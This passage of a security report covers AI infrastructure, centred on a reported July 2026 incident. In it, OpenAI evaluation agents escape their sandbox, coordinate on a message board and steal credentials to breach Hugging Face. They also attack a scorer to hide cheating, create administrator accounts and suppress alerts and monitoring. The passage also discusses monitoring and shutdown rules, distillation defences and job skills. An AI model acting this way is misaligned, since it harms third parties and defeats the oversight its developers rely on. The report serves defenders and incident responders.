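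Anthropic published a fairly detailed list of ten controls in its February 2026 risk report, and its August report lists the same ten. Besides egress limits and approval by a second employee, Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices and only approved devices to log in to systems that hold weights. People with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Operations on sensitive resources fail if they come from outside approved networks, which would make a stolen key much less useful to an attacker like the one Sysdig observed. The August report notes caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version omits the details.

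Anthropic aims these controls at criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes states that use new chains of attacks. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The programme therefore does not cover the employees best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, having previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

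Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its own commitments. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The company explains that it can't commit to this unconditionally because its decision depends on what its competitors do.

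In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for intruders and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that an earlier version reserved its highest level, 4, for models that could fully automate the work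 of Google's AI researchers.

OpenAI's framework calls for encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit and for having several people approve sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, while developing its Astra model. After the July intrusion, OpenAI also began tightening the isolation and monitoring of its research environments, according to CPO Magazine. Encryption protects stored weights if a disk or backup is stolen, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder with full control of that server may still be able to read them.

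### Copying a model through its API

Someone who can't access a model's weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does by sending many prompts through its API, saving the replies and training another model on them. This is called distillation. The new model has different weights and may be good at only some of the original's tasks.

Egress limits don't help against distillation, because customers pay for the replies and the amount of data is small. Anthropic's August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, treats distillation as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they improve another model at high-risk work such as coding or cyberattacks. If each transcript is 20 kB, 10,000 of them total 200 MB, which takes only 33 minutes to transfer at 100 kB/s.

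Detection has to rely on the pattern of requests. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on requests per set of credentials, but a copier can spread the work over many accounts. Collecting 10,000 transcripts through 100 accounts takes only 100 per account, which looks like ordinary use. The provider then has to link the accounts, for example by finding similar prompts, shared payment details or identical timing.

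That kind of search requires records that go back some time. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says this is because some cyberattacks and weapons projects look harmless when each request is viewed alone, and because it ​caught several attacks from stolen customer accounts only by comparing many requests. The same records would help expose distillation. Customers who chose Anthropic because it kept none of their data may object.

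Companies can also make the transcripts less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. On its Fable 5 model, a smaller model also paraphrases the longer passages that the main model writes between tool calls. To measure the effect, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced how much these models gained in coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. The company describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

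In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described seven kinds of misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including distillation. The only case that involved Anthropic's most capable models was one of distillation.

Stolen API access can expose a model that isn't on general release. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic got hold of an API key through a weakness in a data-collection platform. With that key they could use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights or customers' data.

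## Responding to an incident, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Responding to an intrusion in an AI cluster can interrupt a training run that costs thousands of dollars an hour. The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own AI agents carried it out, and both companies published detailed accounts.

### What each step costs during a training run

Suppose a training run uses 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or $20,000 an hour in total, and saves a checkpoint every hour.

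| Step | What the team does | Cost to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copies logs, disks and memory from suspect machines | A pause while those machines are offline |
| Stop workloads | Pauses or ends jobs the intruder can reach | $20,000 an hour, plus up to an hour of lost work |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels keys and tokens and issues new ones | Failure at the next checkpoint if the job still has an old key |
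| Rebuild machines | Reinstalls them from clean images | A wait, or slower training on fewer GPUs |
| Verify weights and data | Compares files with trusted records | Little if they match, possibly days of work if they don't |
| Notify others | Tells customers, suppliers and the police | Almost nothing |

The response team preserves evidence first because the later steps destroy it. Deleting a pod usually deletes its temporary files, and ending a program releases its GPU memory. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the team can copy it from only a few suspect machines. Logs are easier to preserve if the cluster sends them to separate storage where an intruder can't alter them.

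Isolating one machine stops the whole training job, because the others need its results. If spare machines are available, the team can swap one in and restart from the last checkpoint, losing at most an hour of work.

The team should cut the intruder's network access before it replaces credentials, or the intruder may steal the new ones too. Cancelling stolen tokens achieves little if the intruder also has the signing key, because a server accepts any token signed with that key and the intruder can make more. In July, agents obtained signing keys from both companies.

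To verify weights, the operator needs a hash of each file, calculated when the job saved it and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. Rehashing a two-terabyte checkpoint at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes. A match proves that the file hasn't changed since the first hash, but not that it was sound when saved. If an intruder altered the training data on Monday, Tuesday's checkpoint would have a valid hash even though its weights were bad. The safest choice is to restore a checkpoint from before the intruder arrived. If that checkpoint is four and a half days old, the company loses 108 hours of training, worth about $2.2 million in this example.

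An intruder may also destroy the weights. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that Sysdig found a version of the Jadepuffer ransomware aimed at trained models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Keeping a backup protects against this loss but creates another copy that could be stolen.

### One intrusion, seen from two companies

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents being tested escaped their environment through flaws in a server that supplied software packages, then used exposed credentials and malicious datasets to enter Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6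 Sol.

| Time (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads responders to the agents, but the evaluation continues |
| 5 July | | After another alert, responders take the package server offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in its later reconstruction, outside its own systems | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production server gives an agent confidential data | |
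| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a production server | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts access | |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | An alert reports unusual activity by package server accounts |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
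| 20 July | Confirms it has already replaced two credentials that OpenAI found | Links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

These times give the following delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First confidential data leaves Hugging Face | Last recorded action | 2 days 10 hours |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | Last recorded action | 1 day 22 hours |
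| Agents reach the internet on 8 July | OpenAI's 19 July alert | 11 days 12 hours |
| First confidential data leaves Hugging Face | OpenAI's 19 July alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's 19 July alert | It begins stopping the evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI makes the link | 4 days |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion in under three days, which was quick by ordinary standards. The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 14 days. But the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised program to administrator access on several clusters.

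OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it already had, because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server.

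The companies had been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI asked about its own data. If Hugging Face had already found that address and the two had shared their findings, they could have made the link on 17 July. OpenAI might then have stopped the agents before they broke into more of its systems on the 19th.

### Why the alerts didn't bring an immediate response

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security telemetry. Correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

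The company's longer report, published on 27 July, is more critical of its detection. noze's detailed summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, explains that several security tools raised signals during the attack. The system should have connected these signals and raised their severity, but it didn't, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was under way. Correlating signals did eventually reveal the intruder, but too late to prevent most of the damage.

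Many of the signals were easy to dismiss because the defences had worked. Hugging Face's systems blocked many forged requests over several days, but nobody reacted, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. Security teams often treat blocked attempts as merely informational, but here the agents kept trying until something succeeded. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of a successful path hidden among thousands of failures. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising the priority of blocked attempts when their number jumps.

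The weekend timing probably made things worse. The agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and the company cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to learn what the agents had done before it could be confident of removing them. The final reconstruction covers 17,613 actions, 44% of them on 11 July. Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from a hosted sandbox outside both companies, which the agents had used as a base, and then matched those logs with records from its own systems (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

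The first analysis covered more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face ran language model agents over the whole log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails. This took hours, and the company estimates that the same work would usually take days.

Besides speed, another benefit was a more complete list of the stolen secrets. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the encoding, according to noze. Revoking only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the intruder with most of the stolen ones. This is a good reason to replace credentials broadly after a serious intrusion, as Hugging Face began to do, without waiting for a complete list.

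AI agents also leave misleading evidence. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security chiefs, describes the problem in a post for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The logs contained long passages of the agents' reasoning, and the agents had scattered test code that responders couldn't tell from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Lee prefers rebuilding machines to cleaning them on the basis of an attack path that an agent may have partly invented.

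Motive is also hard to infer from logs. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, whose staff spent six days at OpenAI and could read the agents' reasoning, disagreed. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

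### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code and commands. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

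The providers have a reasonable case for their filters. The text of an attack is the same whether an investigator or a criminal submits it, so a criminal could easily get around a filter that let through everything labelled as forensic work. OpenAI found that the filters on its customer products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe, and an investigator has to submit much of the same material. Hugging Face didn't conclude that providers should remove the safeguards.

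Still, the filter hinders responders in the middle of an incident. Providers could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance, so the filter could consider who the customer is as well as the text. Lee recommends that a company have a tested model of its own rather than rely on such exceptions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* suggests testing forensic tools on real malicious files before an incident.

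A local model should run on hardware outside the cluster under attack. It also needs a realistic test, since a model that summarises ordinary logs well may fail on encoded ones. A team could run the model on logs from an old incident with a known outcome and check whether it finds all the stolen credentials.

### Checking what the agents changed

Hugging Face distributes software and models to many users, so tampering could have spread far beyond its network. The agents gained write access to its source code. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published container images and packages had the expected hashes. The review also found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The only customer content it found the agents had read was five datasets, which appeared to be related to the security tests.

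According to OpenAI's account, on 13 July agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. The proposal triggered an automatic build job, which sent a signal over the network. The proposal was later closed and the branch deleted, and nothing reached a released product. Anyone who compared only the current code with a trusted copy would therefore have found no difference. Responders also need the history of branches and build jobs, from logs that an intruder with access to the code can't edit.

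Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even when a company reports finding no bulk copying in the logs it reviewed, some data may have left by another route. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried to contain its agents once. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the package server, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, but agents were on the internet again less than two days later.

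The repair had closed the known routes, but the agents found others. Senior staff in charge of incident response didn't know that agents were sharing techniques on a message board. If they had, they might have treated the whole group of agents as the intruder and kept the cyber evaluations off. Instead, the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The response after the 19 July alert was much broader. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI:

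- shut down six pods that agents had created
- disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to exchange messages
- removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created

It blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and cut off outgoing network access for the affected research environment. It also reinstalled machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

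In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first evaluation shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine in the cluster. The agents that regained administrator access that day used leftover key material that other agents had stolen in the earlier attack, six days before.

Stopping the models completely took longer still. A company can't stop a model quickly unless it knows where every copy is running. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family and restricted access to the weights, but on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic.

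OpenAI also stopped training the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. The intrusion was not the only reason for these interruptions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. OpenAI had also concluded that another model, Astra, presented a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy called for a pause in that case.

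### Paging and shutdown rules

OpenAI has since extended a system in which language models read its agents' written reasoning and actions. The monitors now cover reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models, and the company aims to include every workload in which a model can use tools. It has set these rules for what follows:

1. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light.
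2. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
3. If the teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

The third rule requires responders to have proof that an alert is false before they advise that a run can continue. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue without such proof. The rule's effect still depends on what counts as false, because a responder could accept that agents were scanning the network and still dismiss it as harmless test behaviour. OpenAI is therefore writing a list of behaviours that must be escalated, such as agents coordinating without permission.

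False alarms will interrupt some legitimate work. In the earlier example, a half-hour pause costs $10,000, plus the time to restart. That seems reasonable for a few alarms a month, but not for dozens a day. Evaluations are usually much cheaper to pause than training, so a company could set a lower alarm threshold for them.

The rules can take up to an hour in total, which is fast enough for only some attacks. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first confidential data leaked. A pause an hour after the leak would have come too late to prevent the posting, but more than ten hours before the first command ran on a Hugging Face server.

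OpenAI was also developing two kinds of shutdown tool in August. One would find and stop evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. The other would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page. The second would help most at night and at weekends, and all three alerts OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend. Shutdown tools should run under accounts that the agents can't reach, because agents in this incident created their own administrator accounts.

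### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been on the internet for over three days by then and often reasoned explicitly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. OpenAI also tried its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before they run, on recordings from the incident. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording.

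But the claim relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what the agents had done. A detector usually does well on the case that prompted it. The technical report gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. If the monitor had also paged staff about hundreds of harmless runs that week, they might have ignored the real alert. METR and Redwood Research didn't settle the question, because their review left out OpenAI's planned repairs.

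Agents may also learn to get around the monitor. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Paging someone would have helped only if they had acted on it. OpenAI received useful alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but neither led it to stop the evaluations for long. A better test would freeze the monitor and run it on attacks its developers haven't seen, mixed with thousands of ordinary runs. The results should include how often staff stopped the right experiment and how long they took.

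### Criticism and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's handling of the warnings before the intrusion drew the strongest criticism. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's team knew agents were exploiting the package server but didn't add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit credits OpenAI with publishing the details but thinks they make the company look worse, and complains that OpenAI's report gives other defenders little practical advice. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response.

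Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the internet and led to a conviction. One reader replied that prosecutors would have trouble proving intent and that the case looked more like recklessness.

The states have taken the lead so far. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

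California claims that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems, in breach of the state's unfair competition law. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

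Bonta describes the intrusion as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that in these incidents OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. The number could partly depend on how carefully OpenAI looked for such cases.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement to CBS News, quoted in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, it calls its work since July to understand and correct its models' behaviour "extensive and transparent". When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on either claim. A ruling could help establish what a developer must do when it first sees agents leaving a test environment, including whether it may let the evaluation continue.

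## What security engineers on AI infrastructure need to know

Companies that run AI infrastructure mostly hire people with general security skills and let them learn about AI systems on the job. Of nine employers that recently advertised for detection and response engineers, only one required knowledge of machine learning systems.

### Nine job advertisements

The nine advertisements come from three kinds of employer, and those that carry a date are from September 2025 to July 2026:

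- **AI laboratories:** OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Detection and Response* and Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*
- **GPU clouds, which rent out computing power:** CoreWeave's *Detection & Response Engineering*, Nebius' *Detection & Response Engineer*, Fluidstack's *Staff Detection Engineer* (2026) and Lambda's *Security Engineer* (2025)
- **AI application companies:** Writer, Harvey's *Detection & Response Security Engineer* and Sigma360's *Lead Security Engineer, Detection & Response* (2026)

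In the table, "yes" means the employer expects the skill, and "option" means the skill is one of several backgrounds the employer accepts. "Plus" means the skill is an optional extra, and "duty" means it appears only in the description of the work. OpenAI doesn't separate required skills from desirable ones, so a "yes" for OpenAI is weaker than a "yes" for the other employers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | CoreWeave | Nebius | Fluidstack | Lambda | Writer | Harvey | Sigma360 |
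|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Option | Yes |
| Cloud platforms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Option | Yes |
| Identity systems | Duty | No | No | No | Duty | No | No | No | Duty |
| Kubernetes | Yes | Plus | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Linux or other operating systems | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
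| Detection engineering | Yes | Option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duty | Yes |
| Forensics | Duty | Plus | No | Yes | No | Plus | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automation | Yes | Duty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duty | Yes |
| AI or GPU systems | Duty | No | No | Plus | Plus | Duty | Yes | No | Duty |

Seven of the nine employers expect programming, and seven expect detection engineering. Nebius tests both, with an hour of live coding, an hour on security and 90 minutes on incident response.

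All four GPU clouds want engineers who know operating systems, probably because they run the machines themselves. Lambda expects engineers to understand Linux from the kernel up to the application, and CoreWeave wants familiarity with sources of system events such as eBPF. OpenAI looks for people who can reason about firmware, the lower-level software built into hardware.

The application companies vary the most in what they ask for. Writer wants three years' experience securing AI or high-performance computing systems, while Harvey doesn't ask for AI knowledge and prefers people who have broken into real systems with permission. In a separate advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Detection and Response*, Writer accepts three years' experience securing either AI or distributed systems, so a candidate could qualify without having worked on AI.

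Only three employers mention identity systems, and none lists them as a required skill. This is surprising because stolen keys and tokens were central to the LiteLLM malware, the intrusion Sysdig reconstructed and the attack on Hugging Face. Some employers may count identity as part of cloud knowledge. Identity systems are worth learning thoroughly for this work, including how a cloud provider issues a temporary token and which logs record its use.

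Job advertisements show what employers request, which may differ from what makes an engineer effective. Employers can ask for skills that nobody they hire has, or leave out skills they take for granted. For example, CoreWeave, a cloud company, doesn't mention cloud experience. Nine advertisements are also too few to represent the industry.

### The vulnerability researcher and the detection and response engineer

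Vulnerability researchers try to find flaws before attackers do. They write harnesses, read code and judge whether crashes are exploitable. NVIDIA's *Offensive Security Researcher* role requires at least 12 years in security and experience with C, assembly language, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its machine code) and fuzzers such as AFL and syzkaller. Its *Senior Offensive Security Engineer* role requires C, ARM assembly and Python, and GPU computing experience is an advantage.

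Neither NVIDIA job requires CUDA, but most of the bugs that NVIDIA's cuFuzz found were in GPU code. A researcher who works on AI infrastructure should therefore be able to read CUDA as well as C++. Nebius' *Offensive Security Lead* will attack GPU drivers, vLLM and the cluster job scheduler Slurm, but Nebius treats experience with such systems as a bonus.

To judge how serious a crash is, the researcher has to find out who can reach the faulty code and what that person controls. An attacker who chooses both the address and the value of a bad write can often take over the program. If the attacker controls neither, an outage is more likely. A bad read can also be serious if the program sends the result back, as Ollama did.

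A detection and response engineer writes detection rules, investigates alerts and leads incidents, often at night or at weekends. CoreWeave's *Senior Security Engineer I, Advanced Response* has to form a theory of an attack from early signs and explain the risk to senior managers while the attack is still under way. Some engineers specialise, such as OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, who works with the company's lawyers and HR because the suspect may be a colleague.

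Neither kind of engineer needs to know how to design a model, but both need some knowledge of how models run.

| | Vulnerability researcher | Detection and response engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors | How type, shape and memory layout determine which bytes a program touches | How to recognise weight files and estimate their size |
| Inference engines | How the scheduler and KV cache work, well enough to follow one request through the source code | Which processes, accounts and connections are normal, and what the logs leave out |
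| Training jobs | How jobs load data and checkpoints and exchange messages | Who owns a job, which credentials it holds, when it last saved and what stopping it would cost |

The researcher's knowledge of tensors has to be exact. A tensor in PyTorch has strides, which are the distances in memory between neighbouring elements along each dimension. (They are unrelated to the stride of a convolution.) For a table of four-byte numbers with strides *s*₁ and *s*₂, the element in row *i* and column *j* starts at byte

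4 × (*s*₁ × *i* + *s*₂ × *j*)

counting rows and columns from zero. A table with three rows and four columns normally has strides of 4 and 1 and takes up 48 bytes. Its last element starts at byte 4 × (4 × 2 + 3) = 44 and fits. If a file could set the first stride to 8 without a check, the program would look for that element at byte 76, well past the end. A researcher should be able to do this calculation and find the line of code that ought to prevent the error.

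Detection and response engineers don't need that calculation, but they do need to know what normal activity on the cluster looks like. A training job that writes two terabytes every hour may just be saving checkpoints, but they should find out why a notebook read that much even once.

### Four exercises

These exercises run from easiest to hardest. The pass marks are reasonable starting points, and a team can adjust them.

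**1. Fuzz a small file parser.** Write this parser in C, with the two bugs left in:

```
read the letters "TOY1"
count = next 2 bytes             # stop if the file has ended
repeat count times:
    length = next byte           # stop if the file has ended
    copy length bytes into name  # name has room for 32
```

The parser doesn't check that the file has *length* bytes left, or that *name* has room for them. Engineers can fuzz it under AddressSanitizer, starting from three valid files.

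The exercise is successful if the fuzzer triggers both bugs within an hour and the learner reduces the crashing files to 7 bytes for the bad read and 40 bytes for the overflow, then explains why no shorter file triggers either bug. The repaired parser must also reject both files and still accept the three valid ones.

**2. Writing a harness for one library function.** PyTorch's index_select is a good choice because it only copies chosen rows or columns of a tensor, so the result should be exact. The harness can compare that result with the output of a simple loop, without a tolerance for rounding. It should compare the raw bytes, because random input will sometimes produce NaN, which doesn't equal itself.

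To succeed, the learner needs a function that accepts at least half of the inputs and a harness that gives the same result on 1,000 runs of the same input. A colleague then wraps the function so that it returns a wrong row whenever the list of choices has exactly seven entries. The harness must find this fault within ten minutes, without the learner knowing what it is.

**3. The engineer writes a detection rule and measures its false alarms.** The rule should link two events: a program in a notebook reads a cloud key, and someone uses that key from a new network within two hours. The engineer tunes the rule on one set of logs, then tests it on 14 days of different logs. A colleague stages 20 attacks, varying the timing, the program and the network.

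The learner succeeds if the rule catches at least 18 of the 20 attacks and raises no more than one false alert a day. The learner also has to state how uncertain the result is. If the rule catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 68% to 99%. Even if there are no false alerts in 14 days, they could still occur at a rate as high as 3/14 a day, or about one every five days.

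**4. A tabletop exercise on stolen credentials is worth running.** In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident while an organiser gives them new facts. These exercises are part of the job at CoreWeave and for OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead*.

The exercise could begin at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, when someone uses a training job's storage key from an unknown address. The next checkpoint is due in 40 minutes. After 10 minutes, the organiser reveals that three other services use the same key, and after 20 minutes, that the job's owner is on a plane. A second version could start with a supplier's warning, such as Hugging Face's advice to users to replace their access tokens after the July intrusion. The team would then have to find every job that uses one of those tokens.

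The exercise succeeds if someone with the authority to stop the job decides within 15 minutes whether to stop it, and the team's list of systems that accept the key matches the real configuration. Success also requires that an engineer replace a similar key on a test job within a week, to check that the plan works outside the meeting.

### What language models now do

Language models already do much of the routine work in both jobs. They write harnesses, sort crashes and find flaws for researchers, and they gather records and triage alerts for responders. Employers have begun to plan jobs around this. Sigma360 wants agents to handle triage and routine investigation while its engineer designs detections and leads incident response. The hire in Perplexity's *Software Engineer* (2026) will build such agents. A security researcher hired by OpenAI will check flaws that AI agents have found, partly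 by building working attacks.

Surveys suggest that AI saves security teams time but also creates new work. In SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), with 947 respondents, the most common answer about AI's main effects on security teams was less manual analysis (49%), while 36% mentioned new responsibilities related to AI. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work, and 63% had spent more time checking its output over the past year.

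The evidence on job losses is weaker. SANS reports that AI has affected the size or structure of 74% of teams, but it didn't measure whether they grew or shrank. In the same survey, 32% of respondents named security analysts as an affected role. The report's text describes this as a reduction in roles, but the chart's title refers only to changes in tasks, so the figure isn't a reliable count of lost jobs. Fewer than one in five respondents listed a smaller workforce among the main effects.

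Teams seem to lack skills more than staff. In the SANS survey, 60% said skills were the bigger problem and 40% said the number of people was. In ISC2 (2025), 88% of respondents said a skills shortage had caused at least one significant security problem at their organisation. SANS sells training and ISC2 sells certifications, so both benefit when employers worry about skills. Neither survey covers AI infrastructure specifically.

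### What people still have to decide

Models have become good at finding real bugs, but judging the findings is still partly human work. curl's maintainers agreed that most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner described real problems, but classified only a few as vulnerabilities. The classification depended on how people use the program and what its maintainers promise. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 89% of respondents had seen an AI recommendation lead to an incorrect outcome at their organisation. That figure doesn't show how often this happens, or whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

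How well a model knows the environment depends on what it can access as much as on its ability. A model that can read the job schedule may recognise a midnight transfer as a backup. If engineers only discussed the backup in conversation, the model can't recognise it, and a new hire would have the same difficulty. Companies can hand over more of this work to models by keeping better records of who owns each job and why it has its permissions.

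The decision to stop a costly job also involves authority. Suppose that stopping a training run for two hours costs $40,000 and prevents a theft that would cost $10 million. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

40,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.4%

A model can do this calculation, but the result depends on the estimated loss. If the theft would cost only $1 million, the threshold rises to 4%. Someone has to choose the estimate and take responsibility for the outcome. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisations hold the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation goes wrong. An engineer who knows the cluster may also find a cheaper option, such as blocking its internet traffic while training continues.

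People also make bad decisions about when to stop a run. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after tracing suspicious scanning to its agents. OpenAI plans a tool that would automatically end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and companies could agree in advance on similar limits for training runs.

Automation may make it harder to train the people who will make these decisions. Analysts have usually developed their judgement by working through routine alerts, which models now handle. Among ISC2's respondents, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities. Only 4% of SANS's respondents found entry-level jobs the hardest to fill, which could mean many applicants, few openings or both.

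Some junior jobs remain, such as CoreWeave's *Security Operations Engineer* (2026), which requires only one or two years' experience and can count internships. The work includes triage and first-line response around the clock. Where models do the triage, junior engineers can get similar practice by investigating a sample of the alerts a model dismissed before reading the model's explanation.
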